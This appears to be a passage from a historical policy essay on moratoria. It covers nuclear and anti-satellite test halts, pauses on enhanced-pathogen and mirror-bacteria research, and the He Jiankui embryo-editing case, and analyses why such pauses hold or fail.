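The anniversary also prompted a debate about whether the 1975 meeting is a good model. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees its legacy more in the idea that scientists should govern themselves than in any particular rule. Berg had already doubted in 2004 that the method would work for newer disputes. In 1974 scientists had raised the alarm themselves, and they settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form. Later controversies involved more money and deeper moral disagreement. After the 2025 meeting, Cobb was convinced that people should debate a technology before it is commercialised, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict afterwards.

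He also noticed that hardly any participants discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had highlighted them. He left it to historians to discover any secret projects that those attending in 2025 may have been hiding.

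## 1990 to 2026: moratoria on nuclear and anti-satellite tests

Instruments can detect seismic waves from an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, so nobody could hide a large test programme the way the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat. The Soviet Union, Britain, the United States, France and China all stopped testing between 1990 and 1996. By 2026 none of them had carried out another confirmed test, although no treaty in force bans all underground testing.

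### How five countries stopped

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990. Protests in Kazakhstan had already made the main Soviet test site hard to use, and the Kazakh leadership closed the site in August 1991. That October Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium, which Russia later extended. France suspended its tests in April 1992.

Congress forced the halt in the United States with a law of October 1992, which took effect nine days after the last American test and stopped testing for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 tests over three years, mainly to make warheads safer, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the halt instead of using the 15 tests, and from then on it was voluntary. Britain had to stop as well, because it tested its weapons in Nevada.

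China kept testing. Clinton had warned that he would prepare to resume American tests if another country tested. When China did so in October 1993, he ordered preparations, but the United States did not test. China carried out seven tests from that one through July 1996. France resumed testing in September 1995 to check a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations. It stopped after six of its eight planned tests, amid protests around the Pacific, and later dismantled its test site. China began its own moratorium on 30 July 1996, the day after its last test.

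The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty that September. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, but takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Clinton signed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and eight of the other 43 have not ratified it either. This is an extreme form of the minimum-participation clause that Barrett analysed, since any one of the 44 can stop the treaty from taking effect. As his model would suggest, most of the others have stopped testing and paid for a monitoring network without waiting for the holdouts.

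| Country | Tests | Last known test | Position on the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | October 1990 | Signed, ratification withdrawn |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Ratified |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | Not signed |
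| India | 3 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | Not signed |

*Devices exploded together count as one test. Published totals differ slightly.*

### Tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea

India had exploded one device in 1974. On 11 and 13 May 1998 it announced five more explosions, and Pakistan responded on 28 and 30 May with what it said were six. Both then declared their own moratoria. North Korea tested on 9 October 2006, 25 May 2009, 12 February 2013, 6 January and 9 September 2016, and 3 September 2017. The last test probably yielded well over 100 kilotons.

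India's tests met the condition in the 1992 American law, so the legal ban on American testing lapsed in May 1998. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan but did not test. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961 because it wanted to try new warheads, but no large nuclear power had a comparable reason in 1998. India and Pakistan were decades behind, and the United States would have learned nothing from a test about how to deal with them.

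The large powers also had a diplomatic reason not to respond with tests of their own. China and Russia voted for UN sanctions against North Korea, and it would have been much harder to punish a country for testing if the permanent members of the Security Council were testing too. The three outsiders still became nuclear powers, but the moratorium lasted because its members were worried mainly about each other.

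### Why the halt has lasted

By 1992, the United States and the Soviet Union had together carried out more than 1,700 nuclear tests, and their designers knew a great deal about what worked. The remaining question was whether warheads would still work as their plutonium and explosives aged.

Scientists now study nuclear warheads without exploding them. American laboratories take a few warheads apart each year and examine the components. In "subcritical" experiments they use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, but never enough to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Lasers in California produce small bursts of fusion. Supercomputers combine such results into a simulation of the whole explosion, which scientists check against records of past tests. The directors of the three American weapons laboratories must report every year on whether they need a nuclear test, and for almost three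 decades they reported that they did not.

Simulation is a much better substitute for testing when a country has a large archive of past tests to check its models against. This helps explain why France wanted a last series before it stopped for good. A newcomer has little such data, so a test ban favours the countries that tested most, as India complained during the treaty negotiations.

Monitoring removes much of the fear that a rival is testing in secret. The CTBTO runs a network of more than 300 stations that detects seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive material in the air. It picked up North Korea's first test, although the yield was below one kiloton. The organisation says it can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of fast detection made stopping possible. But the stations would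 miss preparations for a test, like those of 1961. Satellite pictures published in 2023 showed new tunnels and buildings at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites.

The United States also has a selfish reason not to resume nuclear testing. Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow if the United States resumed, giving them a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. China has done less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States, so it would probably learn more from each new one. This argument is persuasive for Washington but does not explain why China has not resumed testing. China might gain if countries generally resumed, but it would take the blame if it went first.

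### The strain since 2023

On 2 November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. His government said it was matching the United States, which had never ratified the treaty, and would not test unless the Americans did. Russia remained a signatory and kept operating its monitoring stations.

At the end of October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons testing and already tests weapons in many ways without nuclear explosions. Some people thought the order meant explosions and others thought it meant missile tests, and neither the vice-president nor the defence secretary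 clarified it. The energy secretary then said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions, but within a week Putin had asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

An "equal basis" depends on what other countries are doing, which is disputed at very low yields. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably carrying out tiny nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test in June 2020. They said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China denied the accusation. The CTBTO's data for the day of the alleged test contained only two very small seismic events, too weak for it to identify a cause.

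The United States has since tried to improve its detection of such tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test. Better detection should help settle accusations, but only if the countries making them share what they find. Until then, an unverified accusation could end the moratorium.

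In September 2026, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that a 179th country had recently ratified the treaty. It described the large powers' moratorium as still in place but in question because of American policy. Later that month, the Russian state outlet RT reported that Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, had said Trump's instruction to prepare for tests directly threatened the moratorium's existence. Russia can use such statements to blame Washington for Russia's own preparations.

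### The anti-satellite pledge

In April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to destroy satellites. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in this way. The American pledge was unilateral and had no end date.

Thirty-seven other countries have made the same commitment, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. None of them has destroyed a satellite with a missile. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution encouraging states to make the commitment. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

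Sooi (2023) interviewed diplomats and experts for *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* to find out why so many more countries supported the resolution than joined the moratorium. Some developing countries lacked the technical and legal staff to assess a commitment. The Philippines was considering the pledge but had no anti-satellite missile, and its representative thought countries with the capability should commit first.

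Russia and China objected that the pledge was too narrow because it left countries free to build and deploy these missiles, to test them without hitting anything, and to put other weapons in orbit. They wanted a treaty on space weapons in general. They also argued that the United States had tested its own missile and now wanted to stop others from doing the same. India said it preferred a legally binding agreement and that space debris was a matter for a different UN committee.

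The complaint about narrowness is fair. An official from a US ally told Sooi that the United States wanted to keep some flexibility in space, and that the resolution's wording reflected this. The complaint about American advantage is weaker, at least from Russia, China or India, because all three have already destroyed satellites.

There has been no publicly reported test of the kind the pledge covers since Russia's in November 2021, but countries have continued to compete with other weapons. In September 2026 the United States disclosed that it had weapons in orbit. The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) reported that China tested one of its own in late October. One of the article's sources said the weapon could strike another satellite with a missile or projectile. China had made no pledge, and the American pledge would not have covered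 a weapon launched from orbit.

### Debris as a shared cost

A destroyed satellite breaks into thousands of fragments, each moving at several kilometres per second. At low altitudes most fall back to Earth within months, but higher up they can stay in orbit for decades. About 2,850 trackable pieces of the satellite that China destroyed in 2007 were still in orbit fifteen years later. Russia's 2021 test produced more than 1,500 trackable pieces, and the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules.

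Debris from anti-satellite tests adds up, like nuclear fallout, but it threatens the tester's own equipment much more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such a test could damage satellites that the testing country's own forces rely on. It could also alienate allies, and everyone would know who was responsible.

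The essay also argues that countries gain little from destructive tests. A satellite follows a predictable path and is easier to hit than an incoming warhead, which may arrive at any time among decoys. Missile-defence interceptors use largely the same technology as anti-satellite weapons, so a country can learn most of what it needs by testing interceptors or running simulations. A missile that can carry an interceptor 2,000 kilometres can typically lift it to an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres, where many satellites orbit.

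If this is right, a country does better to avoid debris whatever its rivals do or promise. The October 2026 test fits that reasoning. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) calls it the first of its kind for China and quotes a source who said nobody had spotted new shrapnel in low orbit. China thus avoided harmful debris even though no moratorium covered the weapon.

The incentive is weaker for a country that depends less on satellites than its enemy does. According to The Straits Times, German media reported in late November 2026 that Russia was preparing to put a nuclear weapon into orbit on a satellite, which alarmed NATO officials. Russia had not commented. Such a weapon could threaten whole satellite networks, and a government willing to use it would worry little about debris. Even so, the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026)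 found that countries at war were using only non-destructive means against satellites, such as jamming.

### Restraint or lack of need

A moratorium has depth, by the standard of Downs and colleagues, only if someone would otherwise have tested. The best evidence of depth would be a case where the people running a weapons programme wanted a test and did not get one.

There is no similar evidence that the anti-satellite pledge stopped tests the United States wanted to conduct. The Defense Department strongly supported the pledge because debris would hinder American use of space, and the United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008. An earlier American ban did stop an administration that wanted to test. In 1985 Congress prohibited tests against objects in space as long as Moscow also held off, and the next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, according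 to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*.

China has shown some restraint, but the American pledge cannot be the cause. After 2007 China kept testing its missiles without destroying satellites, and it had done so for years before the United States announced the pledge. A Chinese expert told Sooi that capable countries have no technical reason for another destructive test. The expert added that a country whose survival was at stake might still want one as a signal, and that China opposed the resolution to keep this option open. A serious crisis would therefore reveal more about China's restraint than years of calm. A new interceptor would also be informative, and the Secure World Foundation mentions reports that China may have one. If China relies on near misses to prove that it works, concern about debris is probably shaping its programme.

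The Lowy Institute's article proposes writing the pledge into law as an easier check on the United States. A government that is certain it will never need such a test loses almost nothing by agreeing. Congress has not tried to pass such a law, and American diplomats did not include the pledge among seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space that they presented at the UN in July 2026. This could mean that Washington values the option to test, or that nobody has pushed for a law.

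The nuclear evidence is more mixed. France and China stopped after finishing the tests they most wanted, which suggests they no longer needed to test. The American laboratories' annual reports also suggest a lack of need. But in 1993 the United States gave up tests that its laboratories wanted and the law allowed. The moratorium also affected American warhead design. In 2007, officials chose the one of two proposed designs that was closer to weapons that had already been tested, and Congress later stopped funding the project.

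India is the best example of real restraint. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who helped run the 1998 tests, said that India's hydrogen bomb had fallen short of its intended yield and that the country needed to test again. The government and other senior scientists disputed this. India has not tested since 1998, and doing so could cost it civilian nuclear trade with the United States and other suppliers, which agreed to that trade in 2008 on the understanding that India's moratorium would continue.

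China would be the most informative case if more about its program were public. It is expanding its arsenal quickly after only 45 tests, so its designers may well want to test more. Records showing that they had asked for full tests and been refused would be strong evidence of restraint. Proof of the alleged secret test would show that China had broken its moratorium, but also that fear of detection was keeping its explosions small.

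## 2012 to 2026: research pauses on enhanced pathogens and mirror bacteria

No network of monitoring stations can detect an experiment on a virus, so outsiders must rely on a laboratory's scientists or funders to know whether it has paused. Influenza researchers pledged to pause in 2012, and the US government used its funding to impose a pause from 2014.

### The influenza halt

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had created a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu* describes ferrets as the closest animal model of human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, had similar results. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known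 to have caught it. In December a US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the two teams' papers.

In *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012), published on 20 January, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They would also stop experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets, according to a news release in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Other bird flu research could continue.

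The signers included Fouchier, Kawaoka and leading researchers in Europe, the United States, Japan and China. All the groups known to be closest to the dangerous results had joined the halt, which Szilard never achieved in 1939. The signers said that governments and organisations needed time to deal with the questions the work raised. Popular Science noted that the letter addressed laboratory safety but not deliberate misuse, which had worried the advisory board. The organisers of Asilomar had also left out misuse.

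The pause did not cover publication. In March 2012 the advisory board reversed itself and supported publishing both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and the journals printed them in full in May and June. Unlike the American physicists who kept experimenting in 1940 but withheld their results, the influenza researchers paused their experiments and published. Anyone who had not signed the pause could therefore study the methods while the people who had developed them were not using them. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, trusted both teams but worried about terrorists and about less careful companies and universities. "All we have to do is be wrong once," he said in *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), a report from CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre he directed.

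### How sixty days became a year

The 60 days ran out in March 2012, but the researchers extended the pause so that governments could review their safety rules. By October its three leading signers wanted to resume. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012), they argued that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. In the reviews, a Dutch commission had found the enhanced level 3 containment in Rotterdam still appropriate, while Canada's public health agency had required level 4, the strictest, for H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people.

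On 23 January 2013, forty of the scientists declared the pause over. They wanted work to resume only in countries that had settled the safety questions, and they counted the Netherlands and China among these. Japan and the United States were still deciding. The US delay held up much of the research, because the NIH funded both Fouchier and Kawaoka. Fouchier said the group had not waited for the US decision because nobody knew how long it would take. He planned to restart the part of his work that the NIH did not fund within the next few weeks, but Kawaoka could not restart his own work.

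No one is known to have violated the halt. As in 1974, the main safeguard was the scientists' need to publish. Researchers also gave up less by complying if their governments or funders were reviewing the same work, since they could have lost a permit or a grant by starting early.

The way the pause ended is easier to criticise, because the researchers who had paused also decided when to resume. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. A *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint, though it credited the year with bringing closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits. The gene-splicing pause had ended with one set of interim rules, ready the next day. In 2013 each country had its own rules, and the pause ended when the fastest governments were ready.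 Waiting for every government would have let the slowest hold up the rest, which is the weakness of the minimum-participation clauses that Barrett studied.

### The American funding pause

The US government began its own pause in October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories that summer. It stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. People call such work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology. Researchers could still study natural strains in ways unlikely to have those effects, and an agency head could exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security.

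The NIH stopped 21 projects but let 10 of them restart under exemptions before the pause ended, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS researchers wanted mice for testing drugs and vaccines. The exemptions suggest that the definition had covered much work that officials did not want to lose.

This pause covered more viruses than the 2012 pause but did less to restrain scientists the NIH did not fund. A scientist funded by a company or a foreign government could legally continue the research, and no register recorded how many did.

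| | Influenza halt | Funding pause | Suspension under the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 2012 to January 2013 | October 2014 to December 2017 | From May 2025 |
| Who called it | 39 researchers in several countries | US government | US government |
| Work covered | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Enhancing influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Dangerous enhancement of any pathogen |
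| Main outsiders | Anyone who had not signed | Researchers with private or foreign money | Researchers with private or foreign money |
| What followed | Work resumed country by country | Case-by-case review | A funding ban, with flagged projects still suspended |

In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and a panel at HHS began to review individual proposals before the government funded them. The panel's criteria included whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. In 2018 it approved influenza projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, the two scientists whose experiments had started the controversy. The public didn't learn of the approvals until 2019, when *Science* reported them. Few proposals reached the panel, because the funding agencies decided which ones to send.

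The Biden administration published a broader review system in 2024, but it still let agencies such as the NIH decide which experiments needed the tougher review. The Trump administration suspended the system before it took effect, according to Reason (2025).

### The order of May 2025 and the policy of July 2026

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and to suspend funding for such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The following month the NIH told grant holders that this applied even to collaborations it did not fund, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine. The new policy was due within 120 days, but the White House released it on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

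The United States Government (2026) policy turns the suspension into a permanent ban on federal funding. It covers all pathogens and lists seven kinds of result, such as making a germ more harmful or reviving an extinct one. The ban applies to research that is meant to produce such a result, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and that could have serious consequences for society. An independent body, which agencies had to create within 90 days, reviews uncertain cases. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that the ban does not cover their work. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

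A university with federal grants must now report privately funded work of this kind every year. But an institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and according to a footnote, stopping everyone would require a new law. Designing a pathogen on a computer is also still generally allowed.

Forty NIH projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, according to *Science*'s report on the policy (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others involved antibodies and used no live pathogen. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of this research, thought the policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

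Agencies were due to publish detailed guidance in November 2026. The NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page lists the flagged research as paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Tuberculosis researchers have thus lost well over a year to a rule aimed mainly at pandemic viruses. When a pause stops plainly useful work, even people who share its purpose have a reason to oppose it. The signers of 2012 could accept their pause partly because it was narrow.

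### Does a funding pause move work abroad?

Research relocates when a scientist takes a stopped experiment to another country, but not when a foreign laboratory continues work it was already doing. Opponents of funding pauses conflate the two when they argue, as they often do, that the research will move to countries with weaker rules.

There is good evidence that research continues where a pause doesn't apply. Fouchier planned to restart his non-NIH work in 2013 while American laboratories waited, and Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reported that researchers in Canada and China were free to do the same. The American delay gave Fouchier a head start over Kawaoka, but it didn't move his work abroad, because his laboratory was already in Rotterdam.

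The best-known foreign project from the years of the funding pause is not evidence of relocation either. EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, had an NIH grant that paid for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The grant began before the pause and included the Wuhan institute from the start. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether some of the planned experiments fell under the pause. They decided that the experiments did not, provided the researchers stopped work and reported it if an altered virus grew unexpectedly well. Critics later argued that the officials had read the pause's definition too narrowly.

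No well-documented case exists of a scientist moving one of the stopped experiments to another country. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no one kept track of where the 21 teams' staff and ideas went, and a privately funded laboratory need not announce what it does. Still, there are practical reasons to expect little relocation within three years. A scientist who moves needs a high-containment laboratory, trained staff, permits and a new funder, and a researcher with other projects can usually wait more cheaply. (Companies in other fields have looked for permissive countries, as the next section describes.)

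Slower displacement is more plausible. If American funders stay out of a field for a decade, students will train elsewhere and foreign laboratories will set its standards, even if nobody emigrates. This is an inference, but such displacement is more likely under a permanent ban than under a pause of known length.

A government can also restrain research abroad through its funding. In early 2013, the NIH-funded part of Fouchier's work in Rotterdam was held up because the United States had not reached a decision, although the Dutch authorities were satisfied. The 2026 policy gives up that influence in countries of concern, because laboratories there cannot receive American grants and so the government has none to withhold. It may have good reasons not to pay for such work in China, but it now has to rely on persuasion there. The policy "encourages global cessation" of the research but offers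 nothing in exchange.

Each laboratory that does these experiments adds to the total risk of an accident, so an American pause helps unless others take over the work. If the work moved to laboratories with poorer safety, the pause could leave the world worse off. There is a serious lack of good data on whether pauses displace research in this way.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Scientists have tried to stop research to create mirror bacteria before anyone can carry it out. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Natural DNA, for example, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms.

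Such a bacterium might live much like an ordinary one, but other organisms' defences might not work against it. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that antibodies and antibiotics could fail, and the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not detect it. It could then spread through people, livestock, crops and wild ecosystems. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay by the biotechnology company Asimov, proposes judging a new technology by whether it would overcome the protections that keep people safe. By that test, mirror bacteria are among the most alarming prospects in biology, but nobody has made one, so these dangers remain predictions.

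In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger of mirror bacteria in *Science* and published a long technical report alongside the article. Some of them had worked towards creating the bacteria, which they now opposed. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell but gave up the project in 2023 after studying the risks, according to Common Dreams. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) estimated that the ability to make a mirror cell was at least a decade away. Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

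Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would pose no severe risk. This pause has no end date, only a condition for ending it. They also argued that self-restraint by scientists would not be enough and that governments needed to adopt lasting policies.

The scientists planned meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore so that others could examine their findings. At the end of that year the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to work on the problem, warned that other kinds of research could make mirror life easier to create. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board agreed that the ability to create it was growing. Laboratories had already built some mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and the board expected further progress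 to widen "the range of actors who might attempt" the rest.

The funding ban in the American policy of July 2026 covered the creation of mirror organisms. The ban binds researchers with federal money, but according to *Science*, no government has yet prohibited the work by law. China, the European Union and the United States have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. No group is known to be pursuing such a project now.

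Hardly anyone defends building a mirror bacterium soon, but some scientists consider a legal ban premature, and there is disagreement about how much related research to restrict. Chemists have good reasons to make mirror molecules, which can last longer in the body than natural ones and might become useful drugs. Some biologists are trying to assemble ordinary cells from scratch. Neither field has agreed to stop, and somebody could eventually combine their methods to make a mirror cell.

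### Stopping before anyone can start

A pause is easier to join when nobody has much to lose. Biopreparat already had powerful backers by 1974, and Fouchier and Kawaoka had students, grants and an established line of research by 2012. By contrast, nobody is known to have a factory, a military unit or a product that depends on mirror bacteria, so there is no organised interest for a pause to overcome.

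Early restraint also gains more time. An outsider who wanted a mirror bacterium in 2026 would have had to solve problems that no one in the field had solved, and would have relied heavily on what other laboratories published. If the leading groups avoided the hardest steps, the outsider would lose most of that help. The H5N1 pause came after two teams had succeeded, and the journals then published their methods, so a year's halt could not make that knowledge secret again.

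Fear of a rival should also be weaker, because a state with mirror bacteria could not count on protecting its own people or harvests from them. They would be a poor weapon for any government that expects to survive the war. In terms of the earlier tables, continuing alone looks worse than stopping together, and perhaps worse than stopping alone. This reasoning would not deter a terrorist who wanted indiscriminate harm, or a government that thought the warnings were exaggerated. Mirror life is a weakest-link risk, so one such outsider could be enough to cause a disaster.

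Stopping this early limits the evidence about the danger, because nobody can test it directly without making something close to a mirror bacterium. Scientists at Asilomar faced a milder version of the same problem. People who call a ban premature can fairly object that it rests on theory. But the theory does not have to be certain to justify forgoing an organism that no product depends on, especially since much of the medical promise lies in mirror molecules, which scientists can make without building a living cell.

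The present calm is weak evidence that the restraint will last. Researchers have had to give up little so far, although Adamala and others did abandon real plans. The harder choice is which step toward a mirror organism to ban. Banning only the final step would let mirror chemistry develop, but by the time that step became feasible, many laboratories might be able to take it. An earlier limit would give more warning but would also stop some useful research. Setting one will become harder as firms invest, because a company that has spent ten years developing mirror drugs would lose far more by stopping than Adamala did in 2023.

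## 2015 to 2026: heritable genome editing and permissive jurisdictions

By 2015, a fertility clinic with a good molecular biologist could have tried to edit a human embryo. This is far easier than building a mirror bacterium, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012. It cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell changes the sequence as it repairs the cut. Doctors use it on blood or liver cells, where a mistake harms only the patient. Editing a newly fertilised egg is called heritable or germline editing, because the change could reach every cell of the resulting person, including their eggs or sperm, and so pass to descendants.

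A single CRISPR injection into an embryo in a dish might correct a mutation that would cost millions of dollars to treat later. But CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place and often edits only some of an embryo's cells, producing a genetic mixture called a mosaic. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a badly edited embryo may pass the test.

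### What the 2015 summit asked for

In April 2015 Chinese scientists published the first report of editing human embryos with CRISPR. They used embryos that could not develop into babies, but others could go further. That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. Its twelve-member organising committee included David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had both helped organise Asilomar, and Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors.

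*On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the summit committee's statement, says that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight. The statement does not use the word "moratorium", though people often say that the summit called for one. It encouraged laboratory research, even on embryos, as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

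The committee had therefore set preconditions. It named no period after which work could begin, and no laboratory or government signed a promise to wait. For anyone who accepted the conditions, the effect was much like an open-ended pause on pregnancies with edited embryos. But the committee did not say how to measure a societal consensus or who would decide whether one existed, which left room for an ambitious scientist to make that judgment himself.

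### The births of 2018

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The announcement came just before the second international summit on human genome editing opened in Hong Kong. A third child from an edited embryo was born to another couple the following year.

He Jiankui wanted to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling the gene CCR5, which the virus uses to enter cells. The fathers had HIV and the mothers did not. Clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the embryos did not need the edit. The edit also failed to give either twin the natural mutation he had meant to copy, and one twin kept a working version of the gene, so she can probably still catch the virus.

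He Jiankui claimed to be following the scientific consensus, citing a 2017 report by the American academies. They had written that trials of heritable editing might be permissible one day, after much more research, for serious diseases with no reasonable alternative. His project plainly failed this test because there was a reasonable alternative, but he could still use the report to present himself as the first to take a permitted step. A flat statement that nobody should attempt heritable editing before a given date would have been harder to misread.

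Chinese investigators and the court that tried He Jiankui described how he avoided oversight. He raised his own money and forged the ethical approval. China barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so he had other men give blood in place of the HIV-positive fathers. Some medical staff did not know the embryos they handled had been edited. His university, from which he was on unpaid leave, said it knew nothing about the project. He entered the trial in China's public registry only after the twins were born.

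Several foreign scientists knew something about He Jiankui's project. Michael Deem of Rice University, his former doctoral adviser, told the Associated Press that he had been present when participants gave their consent, though Deem's lawyers later denied that he had worked on the project. He Jiankui had also discussed his intentions with at least three Stanford academics, some of whom urged him to get proper approval or not to go ahead. Stanford later cleared all three of misconduct. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy in an email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved and would rather not hear more.

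None of the researchers He Jiankui told about his plans is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities. The 2015 statement had proposed a forum for discussion but no way to report a breach, so it was unclear whom they should have told. During the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, the need to publish had discouraged secret violations. It did not deter He Jiankui, who expected praise for his work and made it public after the twins had been born.

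### China's response and the Russian plan

The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Chinese authorities also barred him for life from working in assisted reproduction. Two collaborators received lighter sentences.

Prosecutors had to charge He Jiankui under a law meant for unlicensed doctors, because the 2003 ministry rules against genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction carried no criminal penalty of their own. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison. In 2024 its science ministry issued ethical guidelines that ruled out clinical research on heritable editing. China had looked permissive in 2018, but these changes made it one of the riskiest places to attempt heritable editing.

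While He Jiankui was awaiting trial, Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told *Nature* in June 2019 that he hoped to produce edited babies too. Rebrikov first proposed to disable CCR5 in embryos of women with HIV who responded poorly to drugs, then turned to deaf couples in which both partners carried two faulty copies of the same gene. All these couples' children would be deaf, so screening embryos could not help them. This made the medical argument stronger, although many people do not regard deafness as a reason to take such a risk.

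Russian law was unclear, and Rebrikov said he would apply for permission. In October the health ministry said that clinical use was premature. The couples also had doubts, and Rebrikov is not known to have started a pregnancy. Unlike He Jiankui, who had worked in secret, Rebrikov was open about his plan, which gave the ministry time to object before anyone was pregnant.

### Two calls for a moratorium

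The Hong Kong summit's organising committee condemned the experiment. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the 2015 position, but the committee also said it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. Some scientists heard this as encouragement at the worst possible moment.

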